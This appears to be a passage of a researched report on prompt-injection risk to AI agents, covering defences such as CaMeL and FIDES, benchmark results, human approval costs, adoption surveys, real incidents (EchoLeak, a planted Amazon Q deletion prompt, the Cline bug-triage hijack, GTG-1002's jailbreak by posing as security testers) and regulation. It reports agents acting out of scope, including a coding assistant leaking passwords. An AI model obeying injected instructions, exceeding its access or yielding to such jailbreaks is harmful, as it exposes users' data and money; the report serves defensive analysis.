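An agent can also plan all its steps before it reads anything a stranger wrote. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, works this way. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined reader, like the one in the previous section, turns untrusted text into values the program can use. Special software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the company's rules.

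In the unread email example, no line of the program searches for tax documents or sends email, and the stranger's message can't add one.

A fixed plan is not enough when the planned action is itself dangerous. *AutoDojo* describes a test in which the user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker had made the file look like an ordinary bill, with their own account as the one to pay. The detector PIGuard removed nothing, and the agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, paid the attacker. An agent with a fixed plan would have made the same two calls, to read the file and to send the money. To stop this attack, the software also has to keep a record that the account number came from an untrusted file, which is why CaMeL tracks values as well as steps.

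### Labels and the check at each tool call

Information-flow control is the general method for tracking values. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

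When software combines two pieces of data, it labels the result as untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and as readable only by people who could read both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anything a model writes gets the combined labels of everything in its prompt, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced the answer.

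Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a rule for that tool:

- **Consequential actions**, such as payments, require that the decision to act came from a trusted prompt. The rule can also require particular details, such as the payee, to be trusted.
- **Sending data** requires either a decision made from a trusted prompt or recipients who may all read the data already.
- **Harmless actions**, such as most searches, are always allowed.

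In AgentVisor, designed by Ying and colleagues, a second model judges each call, and an attacker might mislead that model. The check in FIDES only compares labels, so it involves no judgement that an attacker could influence.

With labels, an agent that reads one stranger's email can do very little afterwards, because its whole prompt becomes untrusted. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a name, as Willison's controller does. The model that plans the task can pass the name to a tool, send it to a quarantined model with a question, or read the text itself, which puts the stricter label on its prompt. CaMeL doesn't let the planning model read the text.

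In the unread email example, the steps are the same as in Willison's design, except that FIDES also labels the messages and the summary untrusted. It can still show the summary to the user, because its rules treat that as harmless. The planning model never sees the request for the tax documents. Suppose that it opens the messages anyway:

1. The prompt is now untrusted, and the stranger's message persuades the model to search for tax documents.
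2. FIDES allows the search because it only reads. The documents it returns carry a label that lets only the user read them.
3. The model tries to email them to the stranger. The decision came from an untrusted prompt, and the stranger isn't on the list of readers, so the code refuses.

FIDES can also handle the harder request from the first section, to find an itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. The user chose the action and the recipient, so the planning model can send the number without seeing it. But if a stranger has emailed a fake itinerary, the partner may get the wrong flight number. FIDES controls who can cause an action and who can receive the data, but it doesn't check whether the data is true. The company could also require the flight number to come from a trusted source, but then the agent couldn't use an itinerary that arrived by email.

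### What the guarantee leaves out

As in Willison's design, the stranger can still distort the summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, and Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that change only the text an agent writes. Those attacks matter most when people act on the text, as in the earlier example of scoring CVs.

Private information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent reads a medical result and then visits one of two public web pages, depending on the result. Anyone who can see which page it visited learns the result, although no private text left the system. FIDES permits this kind of leak. Blocking it would mean banning nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private.

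The labels and rules also have to be right. FIDES trusts its tool descriptions and everything in the user's messages, including any hostile text the user pastes in. *SPA* (2026), which surveys several of these designs, notes that detailed rules for individual tools can express more than simple labels, but the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete. A company with 200 tools has to write correct rules for all of them and check the rules again when a tool changes.

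None of this protects against a model's ordinary mistakes. A model that misreads a trusted request can delete the wrong folder even when every label is correct.

### How much useful work remains

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections on AgentDojo against GPT-4o with no defence, after excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES let 21 through with its checks switched off and none with them on. The table shows how much the checks reduced performance when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it has read.

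| Type of work | Utility: undefended | FIDES with checks | Next step depends on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The losses are greatest in banking and Slack, where the next step most often depends on data. Many of the failures were intended refusals. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules forbid. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values, which a better model can fix. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

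CaMeL reduced task completion even more in an independent test. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacks succeeded against it at most 1.8% of the time, but the five models tested completed only 26–53% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63–90% without a defence. All the successful attacks were in the travel tasks. They may not have been real hijacks, since Costa and colleagues found that every apparent success remaining in their own travel tests was either miscounted or caused no forbidden action.

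Strict designs can also be slow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, agents with defences that control their actions used up to three times as much computation as undefended agents, or refused complex tasks early.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo makes designs that fix the plan early look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. For instance, an agent might discover that it has to log in to a shop's website before it can pay, and then that the login requires a code sent by email. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction will fail.

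The table gives the range across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| Tool filter | 2–8% | 0–4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 30–37% | 1–3% |

CaMeL completed no tasks, because its program couldn't include steps that were unknown when the model wrote it. The tool filter removed tools that the agent later needed. Progent could change its rules, but with more than 30 tools to choose from, its small errors added up until it blocked almost everything. DRIFT, which starts from a plan and uses a model to judge departures from it, kept more than half of the undefended agent's utility.

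These results understate how well restricted agents would do at real work, about as much as AgentDojo's overstate it. Every task requires replanning, and Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, even though a careful agent would often handle a surprise by asking. The models tested are also old. A company's real work will fall somewhere between the two benchmarks, and the company can estimate where by counting how many of its tasks follow a known sequence of steps.

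Some newer designs lose much less utility. ROPE works without a fixed plan. It checks where the sensitive details of each call came from and blocks the call if they came from untrusted content. When *AutoDojo* tested it on the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o-mini, utility fell only from 46.7% to 43.3%, and adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, utility fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some researchers helped build both ROPE and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. *APPA* (2026) addresses a problem with strict labels, which can accumulate until an agent can do nothing. Its software looks for a permitted way to continue instead of ending the task. In its developers' tests, it completed 64–91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

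So the strictest designs don't finish open-ended work, and those that finish some of it have weaker guarantees or have had little independent testing. These designs are much better suited to routine work, which is a good deal of what companies pay people to do.

### Choosing what to give up

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent that works unsupervised can have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to change or send anything. A company deploying such an agent therefore has to decide which property the job needs least.

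The Frontier Model Forum applies similar reasoning to the lethal trifecta, using an email agent as the example. A company could let the agent process only messages from trusted senders, but then the agent can't deal with new customers. It could restrict the agent to part of the inbox, but then the agent can't answer questions about older messages. Or it could allow outgoing email only to approved recipients, but then a person has to send the rest. Each restriction narrows one property of the trifecta without removing it, so some risk remains. For example, the agent can still send an approved recipient something they shouldn't see.

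The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to label any data, but it is crude. FIDES can let an agent have all three properties in one session, as in the tax document example, and block only the action that combines them dangerously. Willison also objected that even two properties can cause a serious loss, such as when an agent that reads invoices pays a thief.

Splitting a job between two sessions can help if the first session reads the untrusted content and the second has the private data. It doesn't help if the first session passes a free-text report to the second, as the research agent did in the earlier example.

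### Human approval

When a job needs all three properties, Meta's rule requires supervision, which usually means that a person approves the important actions. That person can catch things that labels miss. For example, a clerk may know that a supplier never charges in round numbers, or that the company has closed the project named on an invoice. The person can also catch mistakes that the model makes when no one is attacking it.

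Its burden is easier to measure than its benefit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted how often agents had to ask for approval on AgentDojo. The simplest agent asked before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The others asked only when an action failed a label check. Prudentia, the paper's own design, adds to FIDES a planning model that is given the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. The table shows the results with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

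| Agent | Tasks finished with no approval | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Strict controls save work for a company that would otherwise have a person approve every action, because code can approve the actions that are provably within the rules and leave only the rest to the person.

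Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and avoid ten separate requests. But one mistaken approval can then allow several unwanted actions. For example, the user may unknowingly approve an eleventh task hidden in the email in white text.

The researchers assumed that people approve legitimate actions and stop hostile ones, but real people are less reliable. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on the approval fatigue that AI Now warned about, but they didn't measure it. The most direct evidence so far is the test mentioned earlier, in which human reviewers blocked far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. It would be more useful to know how well employees stay attentive over months of approving an agent's payments, but evidence on that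 is scarce.

Approval also changes the break-even condition. If each task's approvals cost *c*, and the person misses a share *m* of the attacks that reach them, the agent is worth using when

*V* − *c* > *q* × *p* × *m* × *L*

In the earlier supplier example, the agent saves $2 per email and one email in 50,000 carries a successful attack. If the worst loss is $500, the expected loss is one cent per email, so a 50-cent approval would waste money. If the worst loss is $200,000, the expected loss is $4 and the agent isn't worth using alone. An approval that costs 50 cents and catches 90% of attacks cuts the expected loss to 40 cents and leaves a gain of $1.10. If the worst loss is the $200 million database, the agent is worth using only if the person approving its actions misses no more than one attack in 2,000, even if their time is free. Approval is therefore most valuable for mid-sized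 losses, and the company has to prevent the largest ones by removing the agent's access.

Requiring human approval also limits speed. A person who spends one minute on each request can clear 480 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are waiting. A request made at six in the evening may wait until morning. A proper check often takes longer than a minute. For example, someone confirming a supplier's new bank details has to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

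### Three jobs

The three jobs below need different limits. An agent that summarises internal files doesn't need to send anything, so the company can remove its ability to send with almost no effect on its work. One that handles customer email has to read what strangers write, so the company should restrict which records it can open and whom it can answer. For invoices, the main protection is to take the account number from the company's register, never from the invoice. This would have stopped the fake bill in *AutoDojo*'s test, whatever the bill looked like. The last column is a judgement based on the results above, since nobody has tested these exact combinations.

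| Job | Limits needed | Usefulness left |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal files | Read-only access to the relevant folders; no outbound traffic; summaries go only to people who may read every source | Nearly all of it, though a planted document can still distort a summary |
| Handling customer email | A quarantined reader sorts messages; access only to the verified sender's record; replies only to that sender; a daily cap on refunds; staff approve exceptions | Most routine requests; staff still handle complaints and unusual cases, with drafts from the agent |
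| Paying invoices | Payee details from the supplier register; amounts must match an order; daily cap and a delay before payment; a person approves new suppliers and changed bank details | Automatic payment of matching invoices from known suppliers; little time saved on new suppliers or disputed bills |

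## What adoption and real attacks show so far

The evidence is mixed on whether attacks are blocking the adoption of AI agents. There is some evidence that companies are keeping agents away from consequential work and citing attacks as the reason, but also some that they are giving agents more power even where controls are weak and agents have already failed. Most agents still do limited work under some supervision, but the people who build them mainly attribute these limits to unreliability, and real attacks have caused little known damage.

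### How many organisations run agents

Official statistics track companies' use of AI much better than their use of agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Two-thirds of these firms used AI only to support people's work. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models in June 2026, but its list of AI types has no category for agents.

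*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about one business in 90. These data are old for such a new technology, and the interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each business, who may not know what other staff use.

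Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% were deploying agents. The share using agents in at least one function could be much higher, because one company may use them only in IT and another only in sales.

A survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) suggests much wider use. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 46% of its respondents were already scaling agents across several departments and production workflows. But TechInformed notes that EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents. Both sets of figures could be right if agents are common among large companies that have decided to try them but still rare in the economy as a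 whole. None of the figures is newer than the summer of 2026, and use has probably grown since.

### What companies let agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has the best academic evidence on how much agents are allowed to do. It is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, carried out between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five.

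Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave the agent a fixed workflow. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox.

Many of these agents read much more than they change. One investigates faults in live systems and writes a report, and engineers decide what to do. Some others can make changes, but only in a sandbox, where software checks the changes before they go live. About half of the surveyed systems mainly serve the company's own employees, but 69% retrieve confidential data. So agents in finance and healthcare mostly prepare work for people, and the fact that a company operates in a high-stakes industry is weak evidence that its agents take high-stakes actions.

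The teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took too long. These limits resemble the confinement that some security researchers predicted, but attacks don't seem to be the main cause. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In interviews, teams put correctness ahead of security and often relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep agents secure.

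The same restriction can protect a company from both errors and attacks, so companies may loosen their restrictions once models make fewer mistakes, even if the models are no harder to hijack.

The study can't show how many companies refused to use agents, because it describes systems that had at least reached a pilot. A bank that rejected agents for fear of prompt injection would not be among the 86.

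Usage data shows more directly what agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents.

| Type of tool call | Share |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Nearly 50% |
| Agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
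| Action appears irreversible | 0.8% |

The 0.8% figure may understate the risk per task, because a single task can involve many tool calls. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including one. They are probably concentrated in fewer tasks than that, but the share of agents that can do something irreversible could still be higher than 0.8%. Anthropic also couldn't always tell whether actions were real, so some of its riskier and more independent examples, which included retrieving patients' records, repairing live web applications and trading cryptocurrency, may have been tests.

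People supervise agents less closely on harder work. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Experienced Claude Code users also supervise less. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected this data. Auto mode is now the default, so approving every action has presumably become less common.

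Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still watching. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) give this some support in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results. But the most common reasons for interrupting Claude Code were to supply missing context or corrections and to complain that it was slow or doing too much. It isn't clear that the same users would notice a prompt injection.

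Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. The longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that users' trust and habits limit autonomy, as does the models' ability. If fear of attacks were the main limit, the longer runs would mean that experience had calmed that fear. But a user who has never noticed an attack has learned little about how likely one is, and Rehberger warned about this drift toward trust without evidence of safety.

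### Whether security has stopped projects

Some companies have banned particular agents. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now, and in February 2026 WIRED reported that Meta and other technology companies had restricted their staff's use of OpenClaw. Fredrikson's account of engineers pressing their employers to allow OpenClaw also implies that some employers had kept it out. But a company can ban OpenClaw and still pay for Codex or Claude Code, so such bans limit staff to products with a vendor responsible for their security rather than ruling out agents altogether.

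In a survey for Apono, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, 98% of security professionals said that security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects, according to 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds*. SecurityBrief UK reports that an independent firm ran the survey in December 2025, with 250 senior security staff at organisations with at least 250 employees.

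The three answers are very different, though, and an extra review that takes an afternoon counts the same as a year's delay. The respondents are also people whose job is to raise security concerns. The survey is decent evidence that security adds some work to nearly every agent project at larger companies, but it doesn't show how many projects would have gone much further without the concerns.

EMA's survey comes closer to measuring lost projects. It found that companies had paused indefinitely or formally ended 30% of their agent pilots, and that security was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. These figures suggest that security helped stop about 15% of pilots. That is a substantial share, but a pilot can have several major problems, and security might not have stopped an agent that otherwise worked well. "Security" also covers more than prompt injection. The survey's sponsor, Cequence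 Security, sells protection for agents.

Most British businesses surveyed by DSIT said that concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. The most common reasons for not adopting it were that they saw no need for it and lacked the skills. Agents were harder to introduce than other kinds of AI, with 32% of businesses reporting significant barriers, compared with 18% for text generation. But few of the businesses had tried agents, so the survey is better evidence about chatbots than about agents.

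Security staff at large companies may therefore be right that they have slowed agent projects, even though security is a minor reason why most businesses have no agents. For example, solving prompt injection would not give a small building firm that sees no use for AI a reason to adopt agents.

### What the 65% figure measures

EMA's best-known finding is that AI agents had acted outside their intended scope or authorised access at 65% of the organisations it surveyed. That 65% is made up of 36% that reported a near miss, caught before it did material harm, and 29% that reported a measurable impact.

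EMA's 65% figure covers mistakes as well as attacks, so it doesn't measure how often prompt injections succeed. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a mistake of the kind it would include, in which no one attacked the agent. During a routine review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file. It collected the computer's environment variables instead, which included working passwords, and leaked them.

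The survey is more useful as evidence of what companies will tolerate. Since 65% had seen an agent exceed its limits and 46% were scaling up, at least 11% were scaling up after seeing an agent exceed its limits, and the overlap may be much larger. Kolter argued in 2025 that no company would use an agent that usually works but sometimes leaks private files. Some companies have continued after failures of some kind, but the published percentages don't show whether these include any of the 29% that suffered a measurable impact.

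Companies also seem to overestimate their controls. EMA found that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents access on the principle of least privilege. About a third checked an agent's authority at the time it acted. The argument that attacks will block adoption assumes that buyers withhold dangerous powers from agents, which doesn't fit this behavior.

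### Attacks on commercial products

Most of the famous attacks on agents are demonstrations. One of the best known is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Capstone Technologies Group's *GTG-1002 Abuses Claude Code While EchoLeak Hits Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that it was a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim didn't have to open a link or a file. The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material. It could then follow the email's hidden instructions and put the material into a web address that the employee's browser would load automatically.

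EchoLeak had all three elements of the lethal trifecta, in a product that many large companies use. But Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published its findings, and said that no customers had been affected.

Researchers continue to find such flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory. These were also demonstrations, so they show that skilled people can still get into current products but not how many criminals are trying to.

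Coding agents have faced real attacks. In July 2025 someone submitted a prompt to the public code repository for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. It told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly released the prompt to users, but later said that no customer's resources had been affected.

In February 2026, an attacker released an altered version of the coding agent Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public, and instructions in the title of a report could hijack that agent. The attacker apparently used this weakness to get the credentials for publishing Cline. The harm was small because OpenClaw is not malicious software, but the attacker could have used the same access to install something that stole passwords.

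The Cline attack is better evidence for the pessimists than EchoLeak, because a stranger actually carried it out and it affected people who had never interacted with the hijacked agent. The risk was also unnecessary, since an agent that only sorts bug reports does not need to run where an attacker could use it to reach the credentials for publishing software.

Criminals and spies have also used jailbreaks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The group got past the model's safeguards partly by claiming to be doing legitimate security testing. The victims in this case were not Anthropic's customers, so an attack like this gives companies little reason to stop using Claude Code, however much it harms others.

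### Hidden instructions on the open web

Two large studies have searched the public web for prompt injections, and both found that very few were serious attempts at crime. In one, reported in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The company looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away.

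Google found a small number of prompt injections that tried to steal data or delete files, but these mostly looked like experiments by individual website owners. It saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

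*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. In 80.6% of cases, the website's own operator had put the text there. The researchers then added injections from two other search services, for a total of 15,387, and sorted them by purpose, with some having more than one.

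| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these prompt injections therefore come from website owners who don't want AI companies to collect their content. Most of the injections are also weak. In 5,200 tests, 13 models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the software preserved more of the page's structure.

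In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani draws a more alarming conclusion from similar material, that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon. Sewani works for the security company Forcepoint, which found ten examples on live websites in April 2026. One was meant to make an agent with payment powers send $5,000 through PayPal, another to direct agents to a donation page, and a third to delete files.

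The payment examples look like attempted fraud, but Sewani does not identify a victim or a loss. Other examples on the list asked for a poem about corn or told the model to mention cows repeatedly. Sewani also suspects organised tooling because several sites used the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, but website owners copying a popular trick from one another would also produce this pattern.

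This kind of search can easily flag harmless text as an attack. For example, a report on web injections by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the examples the report quotes. Like an injection, this is text in a web page that instructs machines, but it is meant to protect them.

The searches could also miss the most dangerous attacks. Both relied on familiar phrases, so they would probably miss an injection written like ordinary office correspondence. Neither covered private email or shared documents, and Google's archive omits most social media. The two campaigns that Zscaler found show that criminals do plant injections on the web.

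### Why known losses are few

The number of successful attacks that become public is roughly

*N* × *q* × *p* × *r*

where *q* and *p* are the attack rate and success rate from the break-even condition, *N* is the number of tasks that agents do, and *r* is the chance that somebody discovers a successful attack and reports it. A small result could mean that agents are hard to hijack, that they rarely meet serious attacks, or that successful attacks stay hidden.

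Few real attacks were recorded before the summer of 2026, and models' resistance to hijacking can't explain much of that. Even Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, was easy to hijack in a browser without added safeguards. Safeguards in commercial products helped, but many companies built their own agents without them.

Low exposure is a better explanation. Khodayari and colleagues found attempts to steal data on only ten pages. Even if all ten were among the 1.2 billion addresses in their main search, that would be one page in 120 million. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would meet one about every 330 years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can send email directly to a victim, so the actual risk is higher. But on these figures, even an agent with no defence against prompt injection could have browsed the web in late 2025 with little chance of losing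 data. Criminals also had less to gain because agents had limited powers, which fits Schulhoff's explanation that few organisations had deployed agents.

Poor reporting hides an unknown number of further cases. In EMA's survey, just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. If an agent at one of these companies sent a file to a stranger, the company might never find out, or might not be able to tell whether the cause was a prompt injection or a mistake.

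These explanations have different implications for high-stakes work. If agents are hard to hijack, companies can safely give them more power. If agents have not faced many serious attacks, their good record may end once agents control enough money to attract criminals. If companies are failing to notice attacks, some damage has already happened.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

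Anthropic can test whether fear of attacks has been holding companies back by looking at how its customers' use changed when they switched from Opus 4.8 to the more resistant Opus 5. If the share of irreversible actions rose sharply for agents that read strangers' text but hardly at all for agents that read only internal documents, that would suggest fear of attacks had been a barrier. If it rose equally for both, greater reliability would be the more likely reason.

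Researchers could also follow companies for a year after a serious attack on one of their agents. If attacks block adoption, these companies will take powers away from their agents and not restore them. If they instead fix the flaw and keep expanding their use of agents, attacks are closer to a running cost, like fraud. The study should include companies whose agents failed without an attack, since an expensive mistake might make a company just as cautious.

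A company could estimate how many attacks go unnoticed by planting harmless injections in the emails and documents its agents read. Each would ask the agent to contact an address the company controls, so the company could count how many worked. If 50 worked and the security staff noticed 10, *r* could be at most about 20% for attacks of that kind, and the true number of successful attacks would be at least five times the number on record.

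## What governments, insurers and AI companies can change

Governments, insurers and AI companies can change how much an attack costs, how often it succeeds and who pays for the damage, although no law or standard can make a language model separate instructions from data. They can act on attackers, model developers, companies that deploy agents, or the systems that all of these share.

### Deterring attackers

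Planting a prompt injection to steal is probably already a crime in many countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function with intent to gain unauthorised access to data. That covers sending an email that makes an agent search for tax documents, even if the attacker never logs in to anything. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids sending commands to damage a computer without authorisation, and the wire fraud law probably covers many attempts to make an agent pay a thief.

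The threat of punishment adds to the attacker's costs, so an attack now pays only when

*n* × *p* × *G* > *C* + *s* × *F*

where *s* is the chance that the police catch the attacker and *F* is what the punishment would cost them. If an attacker would pay $1 million to stay out of prison, but the police catch only one attacker in 1,000, the law adds just $1,000 to the cost of an attack. It deters even less when the attacker is abroad or works for a foreign government. The fake documentation page that Zscaler found asked each agent for $3 in cryptocurrency, and few police forces would pursue a stranger overseas for that.

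A broader law might criminalise the wrong people. Khodayari and colleagues found that website operators had planted most injections on their own pages, often to keep AI companies away from their content. The offence would exclude these operators only if it required an intent to steal or do damage.

Cutting attackers off from their victims is often easier than catching them. Both campaigns Zscaler reported relied on high search rankings, so a search engine could have sharply reduced *n*, the number of agents that encountered the attack, without knowing who was behind it. The attackers could build new pages, but that would take time and money.

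### Government tests of models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute both study how easily attackers can hijack agents. They helped analyse the public contest behind Gray Swan's benchmark. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. Attackers succeeded far more often against some models than others, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack.

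Most buyers can't measure for themselves how easily a model can be hijacked. If a trusted institute publishes comparisons, buyers can choose the more resistant models, and developers have a commercial reason to improve. CAISI has reported that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than leading American ones. Because CAISI is an American agency comparing American products with Chinese ones, the finding would be more credible if an institute in another country replicated it.

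In the contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An institute that collects attacks on the most resistant models can therefore use them to test the rest. It also has to guard the collection, since a leak would help criminals attack companies that use weaker models.

American officials see this work partly as a way to speed adoption. In its request for advice on agent security (Federal Register, 2026), CAISI warned that hijacking and similar risks could "curb adoption" of AI. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* quotes CAISI as saying that security concerns in US government agencies "hinder adoption today". The institute campaigns for faster adoption, but the quotation is some evidence that attacks are already delaying agents in government.

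These tests go out of date quickly. After only two months, Opus 5 replaced a model that was far easier to hijack in a browser. The tests also measure only the model, while the damage from an attack depends on the tools and data a company connects to it.

### European law

Two European laws require some developers to protect their products against attack:

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
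| AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attacks | August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting | September 2026 |
| AI Act | High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour | Originally August 2026; the EU has moved to postpone this to December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
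| Cyber Resilience Act | Products must be secure by default and get security updates | December 2027 |

The AI Act's definition of high risk doesn't match the risk from prompt injection very well. It covers a system that scores CVs, which an applicant could manipulate by hiding an instruction in a CV. But it generally doesn't cover an agent that pays a company's invoices, even if a single hijack could cost millions, because the Act mainly protects people's safety and rights.

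The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem more directly. It requires products to be secure by default, a rule aimed at choices like leaving OpenClaw's sandbox switched off. But the Act has much lighter rules for free software that nobody sells, and it may not cover an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers.

The Act also requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this could rule out every agent, because every current model is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. Regulators will more likely ask whether the manufacturer has assessed the risk and limited the damage an attack could do. Until they confirm this, cautious companies may delay products in Europe.

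### The US investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new law because it already enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency sent subpoena-like demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. According to Curi's source, each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC could compare the marketing with the incident records to check whether the companies had promised more security than they delivered.

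The investigation covers safety incidents in general, and prompt injection may be a small part of it. The investigation could lead companies to disclose more or to disclose less. A company that publishes its attack success rates is harder to accuse of deceiving customers, but it also gives investigators a record of its failures. If the FTC punishes companies for what they disclose, they will disclose less, and buyers will know less about which models are safe.

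### When a government suspends a model

Governments can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026, a US export control order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

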